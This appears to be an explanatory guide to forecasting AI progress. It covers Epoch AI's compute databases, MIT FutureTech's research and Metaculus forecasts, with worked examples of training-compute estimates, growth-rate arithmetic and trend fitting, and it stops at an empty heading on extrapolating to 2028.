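# Forecasting AI progress with MIT FutureTech, Epoch AI and Metaculus

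## What the three organisations provide

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) draw on measurements of what developers put into AI systems and get out of them, and on the probabilities that people assign to future events. Three organisations publish a large share of both. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks the chips, money and computing power used for AI models and fits trends to the data. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies what drives progress in computing and how much of people's work AI can do. Metaculus, a website launched in 2015, asks its users how likely future events are, combines their answers and scores them once the outcome is known.

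Forecasting how capable AI models will be in 2030 requires estimating how fast the inputs are growing and how much those inputs improve performance. Epoch's databases mainly track the growth of inputs, and FutureTech's studies mainly examine their effect on performance, though Epoch also measures what models can do and FutureTech also studies chips. Metaculus records what people expect given everything they know, but does not supply measurements or a theory of progress.

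### Epoch AI

Sources give either 2021 or 2022 as Epoch's founding date. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, a group of volunteers began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021 and set up the organisation after their 2022 paper on training compute attracted readers. An early Epoch progress report gives April 2022 as the start and lists a first grant of $1.96 million. Jaime Sevilla, who has a background in mathematics and computer science, became the first director.

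The oldest part of the work is a database that now holds more than 3,200 AI models going back to 1950. For each model, Epoch AI tries to record the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it), the size of the model and its dataset, the cost and the hardware. Other databases cover more than 170 types of AI chip, chip sales, the companies that own and use the chips, and the data centres that house them, which Epoch tracks through satellite images and building permits. Anyone can download and reuse Epoch's data for free, so forecasters can fit their own trend lines to it. Epoch also combines the results of many tests into a single scale of model ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

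Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of headline growth rates last updated on 5 November 2026, is the quickest introduction to this material. It lists the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning it has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An older summary elsewhere on Epoch's site still lists a different data centre as the largest, with 700,000, so it is worth checking the date on any Epoch figure.

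Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Epoch's *Our Funding* lists grants from it totalling about $47.8 million since June 2022, nearly half of which arrived in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work for companies whose progress it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and holds some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks. It does not lobby or recommend policies, and it asks for editorial independence over what it publishes.

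OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch was slow to disclose the funding. In *What is Epoch*, a statement from June 2025, Epoch acknowledges the mistake and says that OpenAI's sole access to the problems had weakened confidence in its models' scores. This is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's FrontierMath results from that period, but it has little bearing on the compute data, which anyone can inspect entry by entry.

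### MIT FutureTech

Neil Thompson, a computer scientist and economist, founded FutureTech in 2019 and still directs it. The group has since raised over $25 million and grown to more than 110 researchers, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's page *Neil Thompson*. MIT FutureTech lists its funders as IBM, Accenture, Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and an AI accelerator that MIT runs with the US Air Force.

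MIT FutureTech mostly produces research papers, and three lines of its work matter to a forecaster. The first is on algorithms, the procedures that software follows. Its researchers reviewed 57 textbooks and 1,137 papers to study how fast algorithms improve. They found that for problems of moderate size, between 30% and 45% of algorithm families had improved at a pace comparable to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip. The second is on hardware, and includes a 2026 paper on technical progress in Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. The third is on automation, and covers which tasks AI can do, at what cost, and whether its abilities improve in sudden surges or broadly and steadily.

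In a May 2026 paper, for example, Thompson, Matthias Mertens and colleagues asked whether the leading developers of language models have private know-how or simply spend more on compute. They estimated how performance rises with training compute across 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, with a separate baseline for each developer and each release date. Any advantage a developer still has after adjusting for compute and release date may reflect know-how. Forecasters need to separate the two sources because an advantage from compute should follow the growth of compute, while an advantage from private methods need not.

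FutureTech's papers go out of date, and it has no continuously updated dashboard of growth rates like Epoch's. But it does make forecasts, and Thompson presented one in an hour-long session at the group's October 2026 conference on predicting AI's future. The AI Risk Repository, the group's best-known product among people who work on AI safety, is a catalogue of risks and contains no forecasts.

### Metaculus

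The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright started Metaculus. In 2022 the company became a public benefit corporation and committed in its charter to widening public access to forecasts (Metaculus, 2022). Deger Turan has been chief executive since 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Vehbi Deger Turan*.

By 2026 Metaculus users had made more than 3.2 million predictions on about 22,000 questions. Questions are about whether something will happen by a given date, when it will happen, or what value a quantity will take, and each has written resolution criteria that determine how it is settled. Questions on when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive are among the most cited. For each question the site publishes the Community Prediction,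 a median of users' current forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. When the outcome is known, Metaculus scores everyone who took part. If the facts stay unclear or the question rests on a false assumption, staff can resolve it as ambiguous or annul it, in which case nobody is scored. In an earlier count by Metaculus, 9,201 of 21,138 questions had been resolved, so its track record covers less than half of its questions.

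Metaculus is a forecasting platform, though journalists and researchers often call it a prediction market. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that its forecasters "do not buy shares or stake any money". In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. Observers read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability, and a trader who believes the probability is 40% can buy the contract and expect to gain 10 cents. On Metaculus, the same person enters 40%. The reward is a better score, a place on a leaderboard and sometimes a share of a prize pool, which is $5,000 for the autumn 2026 Metaculus Cup.

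A trader with a large bankroll and good information can move a market price a long way, but on Metaculus the same trader contributes only one forecast to the median and will barely move it. Metaculus also points out that the probabilities it shows for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes need not add up to 100%. In a market, traders would profit from such a gap until it closed. Forecasting on Metaculus ties up no money, though, which makes it easier to forecast events decades away.

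Metaculus excludes AI forecasting programs, or bots, from the Community Prediction by default, but tests them separately in a series called FutureEval. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The human aggregate is therefore no longer clearly the best forecast on the site.

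Philanthropy has paid for much of the platform. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, lists five grants to Metaculus totalling about $11.9 million. It closed its dedicated Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other programmes.

### Shared people, shared data

Open Philanthropy thus funds all three organisations. In an advertisement for a post starting in 2024, MIT FutureTech described itself as one of Open Philanthropy's ten largest grantees in global catastrophic risk and AI governance. A shared funder does not by itself make two organisations' estimates agree, but Epoch and FutureTech also have closer ties.

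Tamay Besiroglu worked as a researcher at FutureTech and led strategy for Metaculus before becoming Epoch's associate director. *Announcing Epoch*, Epoch AI's 2022 launch notice, also lists Thompson as an adviser. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the paper that led to Epoch's founding, estimated the training compute of more than 100 models, and Epoch and FutureTech both present its findings as part of their own work. Thompson, Besiroglu and Sevilla were among the co-authors of a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

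When an Epoch figure and a FutureTech figure agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may start from the same compute database or the same model of scaling. If two estimates each have a typical error of 10% and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 7%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 9.5%, so the second estimate adds almost nothing. Metaculus forecasts are not wholly independent either, since users can read Epoch's charts before forecasting.

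### Growth rates, doubling times and orders of magnitude

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations, while chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second completes about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, a model from xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros.

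Numbers this large are easier to compare by counting factors of ten, each of which is called an order of magnitude, or OOM. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used a thousand times the compute of one trained with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a difference of three OOMs.

Growth compounds, so a yearly factor multiplies. Epoch's headline figure is that the training compute of frontier language models, those among the largest at their release, has grown 5× a year since 2020. Three years at that rate give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125×, and half a year gives the square root of 5, about 2.2×. To turn a yearly growth factor *g* into a doubling time or a number of OOMs:

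- doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*
- OOMs per year = log<sub>10</sub> *g*

For *g* = 5 the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 = 5.2 months, and the growth is 0.70 OOMs a year. The same sums applied to other rates on Epoch's dashboard give:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
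| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | 0.17 |

OOMs are convenient because they add. At 0.70 OOMs a year, growth by a further factor of 10,000 (four OOMs) takes 4 / 0.70 = 5.7 years. A doubling time of *d* months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*. The three-eras paper put the doubling time of training compute at about 20 months before 2010 and about 6 months after deep learning took hold, which correspond to growth of 1.5× and 4× a year. Over five years, growth of 4× a year compounds to 1,024×, while 5× a year compounds to 3,125×.

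### Intervals, medians and quartiles

Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year for its 5× figure. The method used to calculate such an interval would capture the true value nine times in ten if researchers could repeat it on fresh samples of data. In practice, readers can take the interval to mean that growth rates between 4× and 6× fit the observed models reasonably well and rates outside that range fit them poorly. For some other estimates, such as how many chips each AI developer uses, Epoch gives 90% credible intervals. Unlike confidence intervals, these can be read as a 90% probability that the value lies inside, provided the assumptions behind the estimate are right.

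A confidence interval on a past growth rate is narrower than a forecaster's real uncertainty because it reflects only the scatter of a limited number of models around a line. It does not account for the possibility that growth slows next year, or that compute estimates all err in the same direction. It also describes the average trend, so a single new model can land well off the line without contradicting it. The uncertainty grows as growth compounds. After three years, growth of 4×, 5× and 6× a year comes to 64×, 125× and 216×.

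For questions about a date or a quantity, Metaculus charts show uncertainty by marking the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of the community's forecast. If these were 2029, 2032 and 2040 for a hypothetical question on when an AI milestone will occur, the forecast would give a 25% chance that it occurs before 2029, a 50% chance before 2032, and a 25% chance that it occurs after 2040 or never. Quoting only 2032 as the predicted date leaves out most of this information, including the long tail of late dates.

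The range between the two quartiles holds only half the probability, so a well-calibrated forecaster should see the outcome fall outside it half the time. For a bell-shaped distribution, the 90% interval is about 2.4 times as wide as this range, so a quartile range that is narrower than one of Epoch's 90% intervals isn't necessarily a more confident forecast.

On a yes-or-no question, the median is instead the middle of the forecasters' probabilities. In an example from the Metaculus help pages, three users put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the Community Prediction is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, halfway between the remaining two, although neither has changed their forecast. On a question with few forecasters, a jump in the published probability may therefore reflect a change in who is taking part rather than news about AI.

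## Estimating the compute used to train one model

Few developers publish the number of FLOP they used, so Epoch AI has to work out many of its compute figures itself. At a recent count, it had figures for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%.

When a paper states the total compute used to train a model, Epoch AI enters that number in its database. Otherwise, Epoch either counts the arithmetic operations that training required or estimates the total from the chips used and how long they ran. *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, explains that Epoch prefers counting operations when it has enough detail, because the hardware method usually involves guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

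### Counting operations

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In a dense transformer every parameter takes part in processing every token, and the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token, added up over two stages. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. If the developer runs through the dataset more than once, the token count includes the repeats.

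A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula uses only the parameters that process a given token, called active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. With about 36 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is Epoch's figure. Using all 235 billion parameters would give 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is more than ten times too high.

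The formula is an approximation, and it is less accurate for small models. The original 2017 transformer had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Epoch's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Much of the difference comes from the table that converts tokens into numbers, which holds over a quarter of that model's parameters but needs almost no arithmetic. In today's large models, the table holds a tiny share of the parameters.

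### Counting chip-hours

The second method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run uses. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%. Developers rarely report it, and Epoch has a figure for only 63 models.

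Peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch counts an operation as one FLOP in either format, so a wrong guess about the format can double or halve the estimate.

Meta documented Llama 2-70B, a dense model from 2023, well enough for Epoch to use both methods. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens. Meta also reported using 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Each A100 has a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP per second, and Epoch assumed 40% utilisation.

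- Operations: 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP
- Hardware: 1,720,320 × 3,600 × (312 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The two results differ by about 9%, and the database lists 8.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, roughly halfway between them. Utilisation of 43.5% would have made the two results equal. If Epoch had known only the chip-hours, the usual utilisation range of 30% to 50% would have given an estimate anywhere from 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 9.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is still good by the standards of this database.

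### Models whose developers disclose little

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of closed models from whatever evidence it can find, and its list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP gives the basis for each entry. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, which Epoch converted into a range from 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. For GPT-4, Epoch relied on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, so any error in the GPT-4 estimate carries over to the one for Inflection-2.5.

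When even clues like these are missing, Epoch can infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks.

Epoch tested this method by holding out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1-405B was 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, against a true value of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

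The method also tends to overestimate a new model's compute when comparing it with older models, because developers keep getting better results from the same compute. For this reason, Epoch did not infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch also excludes reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computing while they answer. Anyone studying how compute affects benchmark scores has to remove estimates made with this method first, or the result will partly reproduce Epoch's own curves.

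Each record has a confidence label, which since June 2024 has stood for a 90% interval, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The last column shows the interval for each label, using an estimate of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an example.

| Label | Error either way | Typical basis | Range around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | Reported directly, or only utilisation assumed | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
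| Likely | 10× | A further detail is ambiguous, such as the number format | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Speculative | 31× | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

These labels are coarse. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative record, but if the label is taken literally, GPT-4 could have used only about twice the compute of GPT-3, which is hard to believe. The label also applies to whichever of the compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain. The notes on each record explain the reasoning and are usually a better guide. Even so, a threefold error in one model's compute figure equals about eight months of growth at 5× a year.

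### Grok 4

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, though later undisclosed runs may be larger. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and gave only a broad outline of how it built the model, according to the DeepLearning.AI news article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It cautions that the xAI statements behind its estimates "are often vague".

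The figure for Grok 3 also came partly from a comparison. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that xAI's pretraining budget for Grok 3 was at least ten times the one for Grok 2. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text.) Epoch estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Ten times that is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, close to Epoch's current estimate of 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 3. The article also reports that xAI had 200,000 H100s, which would take 51 days to supply 246 million chip-hours.

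The estimate for Grok 4 depends heavily on how one reads xAI's statements. The launch article reports that training took more than ten times the processing power of the previous version, Grok 3, which would put Grok 4 above 3.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the narrower claim that xAI had spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. Epoch's totals fit the narrower claim. If pretraining was the same for both models and only reinforcement learning grew tenfold, reinforcement learning would have gone from about 5% of Grok 3's compute to a third of Grok 4's.

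Epoch's two figures for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, can also be checked against each other. At an H100's full 16-bit speed, those hours would supply 8.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the total implies 57% utilisation, which is above Epoch's typical range. At the 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion operations a second, it implies 29%. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the same hours would supply only 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It seems reasonable to treat the Grok 4 total as uncertain by a factor of two or three in either direction.

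Estimates of training emissions differ by a similar amount. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Epoch estimates about 154,000. Emissions estimates depend on assumptions about electricity as well as chip-hours, so the difference doesn't show that either compute figure is wrong.

### What counts as training compute

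Epoch's figure for a model covers pretraining and all later training, including reinforcement learning. If a developer builds on an existing model, the total includes the compute used to train that model.

Leaving out the training done after pretraining used to have little effect on a compute estimate. Until about 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That ratio has since fallen. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, took 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> in total, so the extra training made up about 15% of R1's compute.

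The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. The model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining on the export-grade chips they studied. Their appendix uses 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning, which shows how little people outside the companies know about the actual figure.

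Epoch does not count failed runs, small-scale experiments or models that the developer never released, which together take up most of a company's research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Counting everything would therefore multiply the spending attributed to a model by roughly four to ten. The increase in FLOP would probably be smaller, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

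Which of two models used more compute can depend on whether the estimate covers only the final training run or all of development. Epoch thinks that GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. But it estimates that OpenAI's yearly spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

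A large model can generate training material, called synthetic data, for a smaller one. Epoch leaves open whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. The answer could matter a lot for a forecast of what a rival would need to copy a model.

### Which models qualify

To enter the database, a model must have reliable documentation, must learn from data, and must actually have gone through training. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* then sets out which models count as "notable", the group behind many of Epoch's charts. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

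- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task
- historical significance
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the most expensive model's cost if that is higher

Epoch staff can also add models that they judge equally important. The cost threshold rises as the largest models get more expensive. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, so the threshold is now at least about $4.9 million. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch prefers to list the version that used the most compute.

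This produces a selection of prominent models, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out is not a census. Coverage is best for language models since 2018, and the database has only 215 models of any kind from before 2010. One page of Epoch AI's documentation defines "frontier" models as the top five by training compute at release, but its FAQ uses the top ten. Anyone refitting a trend would need to check which definition the downloaded data uses.

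### Revisions and missing figures

Epoch's revisions to its estimates reveal some errors. Its list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, last updated before Grok 4 came out, put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and marked the Grok 3 figure "high-precision". A later table puts them at 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> respectively, which means Grok 3 used 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 rather than seven times as much.

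Missing figures are harder to correct. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose and found that training compute was among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and xAI scored 14. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6.00 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that frontier labs have also stopped publishing parameter counts, which rules out the simple operation count.

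Epoch lists 33 models as above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It has no estimate for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judges only that they probably passed the threshold. It could not rule out that another 22 models also passed it.

The later table of notable models runs to September 2025 but omits GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists seven models after Grok 4, most of which anyone can download. The largest of the seven used 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 3% of Grok 4's total. Because several leading models are missing, someone fitting a line to the table's last few months could conclude that training runs had shrunk sharply.

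## Fitting the growth trend in training compute

An estimate of one model's training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of three. A trend fitted to dozens of models is less sensitive to any single error, and forecasters mostly use Epoch's database for its trends. The fit uses ordinary linear regression on the logarithm of compute, because a quantity that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the growth rate.

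### The procedure

1. Choose a group of models and a start date.
2. Take the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute. Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP becomes 26.7.
3. Plot the logarithms against release dates and find the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points.
4. Convert the slope, which is in OOMs per year, into a yearly growth factor by raising 10 to that power.
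5. Calculate a 90% interval for the slope.

Epoch calculates the interval for the slope using either the standard error from the regression or a method called the bootstrap. The bootstrap randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the models, allowing repeats, and fits the line again. After hundreds of repetitions, the middle 90% of the slopes form the interval.

Epoch's table of notable models up to September 2025 has enough data to try this. It includes 42 language models released since 2020 that ranked in the top five by training compute, among language models, when they came out. The best-fitting line through them is:

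log<sub>10</sub>(training compute) = 24.515 + 0.681 × (years since mid-December 2022)

The average release date of the 42 models is mid-December 2022. The slope of 0.681 OOMs a year means growth of 10<sup>0.681</sup> = 4.8× a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports the same rate, also from 42 models, with a 90% interval of 4.1× to 5.6×. Epoch AI's headline figure of 5×, with an interval of 4× to 6×, is a rounded version of much the same result.

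### Which models to include

Epoch AI gives a headline growth rate of 4.4× a year for all notable models since 2010. The results table below it gives 4.7×, based on 428 models, with an interval of 4.3× to 5.2× that includes the headline rate. Our World in Data, a website that charts Epoch's data, put the rate at roughly 4.3× in December 2026.

The trend for notable models covers systems that vary widely in purpose and training compute. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released FGN, a weather-forecasting model trained with 9.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Grok 4, released a month later, used about 50,000 times as much. Release date accounts for 60% of the variation in log compute among notable models (R² = 0.60), compared with 91% among the top-five language models. The frontier trend is better for forecasting the largest training runs.

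In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted lines to several groups of models released up to May 2024:

| Models | Starting from | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| Top ten at release | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Top ten at release, without two outliers | 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
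| Top ten language models at release | mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |

A top-*n* filter keeps a model if fewer than *n* earlier models had used more compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked sixth when it came out in February 2025, so it passes a top-ten filter but fails a top-five one. But its rank depends on an uncertain estimate of its compute. At the high end of Epoch's range it would have ranked second, and at the low end it would have missed the top ten.

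Such borderline cases have little effect on the slope. When Epoch varied *n* from 5 to 20, growth since 2010 stayed between 5.15× and 5.44× a year. Changing the kind of filter had a larger effect. Epoch previously defined a frontier model as one well above the average for its two-year period, and that definition gives 3.7× a year on the same data.

Growth rates fitted to small groups of models are unreliable. The growth rate for OpenAI's top models was 5.3×, with an interval of 2.5× to 10.2×. For its five flagship GPT models alone, it was 10.9×, with an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×.

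### Start dates and breaks in the line

Language models show how much the start date can matter. In 2017 they used far less training compute than the largest AI models of other kinds, but they caught up around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. A trend line that starts in 2017 includes this catch-up period and gives growth of 9.5× a year. After mid-2020, the training compute of the largest language models grew about 5× a year. Extrapolating the faster rate would have overestimated later growth, because language models had already caught up.

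To test for a change like this, Epoch fits four curves to the same data: a straight line, a line whose slope changes at some date, a line that also jumps at that date, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. Epoch compares them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better.

For models in the top ten since 2010, the straight line scored 239, the line with a change of slope 201 and the line with a jump 195. The line with a change of slope beat the straight line in every one of 1,000 bootstrap samples. That is strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed, probably around 2018, but the rate since then is much less certain. Two Go-playing programs from DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used so much compute for 2017 that they make growth look faster before that year and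 slower after it. With them included, recent growth is 3.3× a year if only the slope changes and 4.4× if the line can also jump. Without them, the figures are 4.2× and 4.8×.

Among all notable models, Epoch found no clear break in the trend. The straight line scored slightly better overall than the line with a change of slope, but the second line scored better in 42% of the bootstrap samples. The second line's interval for recent growth ran from 3.9× to more than 100,000×, because in some samples the break came so late that only a handful of models determined the final slope.

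### Earlier estimates

In 2018, before Epoch existed, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly 10× a year. It also warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. If compute had kept growing 10× a year after AlphaGo Zero, the largest model in March 2023 would have used more than a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out that month.

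In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems, compared with the 15 OpenAI had analysed. They estimated that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, based on only 19 models, and about every 6 months afterwards, based on 98. They also identified a separate group of large models from late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, that used about 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. Training compute in this group doubled every 10 months.

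The separate large-scale group could explain OpenAI's faster estimate. Growth of 4× a year is 0.6 OOMs a year. If the early points come from ordinary models and the later ones from a group two OOMs higher, a single line fitted over five years rises by an extra 0.4 OOMs a year, for a total of 1.0, or 10× a year. But Sevilla and colleagues chose the group's members by judgement, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and were not confident that the distinction was real.

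The estimated growth rate also depends heavily on how one counts the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing huge numbers of simulated games. OpenAI estimated that it used 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. In Epoch's newer table the ratio is only about 1,400, perhaps because Epoch no longer counts the simulated games. Between these two models alone, compute grew 12× a year on OpenAI's figures and 4.2× on Epoch's.

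Epoch's 2024 analysis replaced the three-eras estimates. It used more than three times as many compute figures for models since 2010, and it applied the top-ten filter instead of separating out a large-scale group. Epoch recommended 4× to 5× a year as the baseline growth rate for both notable and frontier models. For frontier language models, the current estimate of 5× a year has since replaced that range.

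### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

A training run can use more compute because it has more chips, runs for longer or uses faster chips. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each of these for frontier models since 2018:

| Source | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | about 33% |
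| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | about 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the three factors multiply. The logarithm of 1.69 is about 40% of the sum of all three. The product of the factors is 3.6× a year, somewhat less than the 4.2× that Epoch measured directly for the same period, mainly because Epoch doesn't have all three numbers for every model. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 of these models and left it out.

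The breakdown helps forecasters because one of the three sources of growth could stop while the others continue. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference only by adding chips faster, which physical and financial limits may also restrict.

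Training costs have grown more slowly than compute, at 3.5× a year according to Epoch AI. Dividing compute's 5× annual growth by 3.5 gives 1.43, so each dollar has bought about 43% more training compute each year, close to Epoch's separate figure of 49% a year for chip performance per dollar. If costs keep growing at 3.5× a year, a comparable record-setting run at the end of 2028 would cost about $39 billion, 80 times Grok 4's $490 million.

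### Extrapolating to the end of 2028

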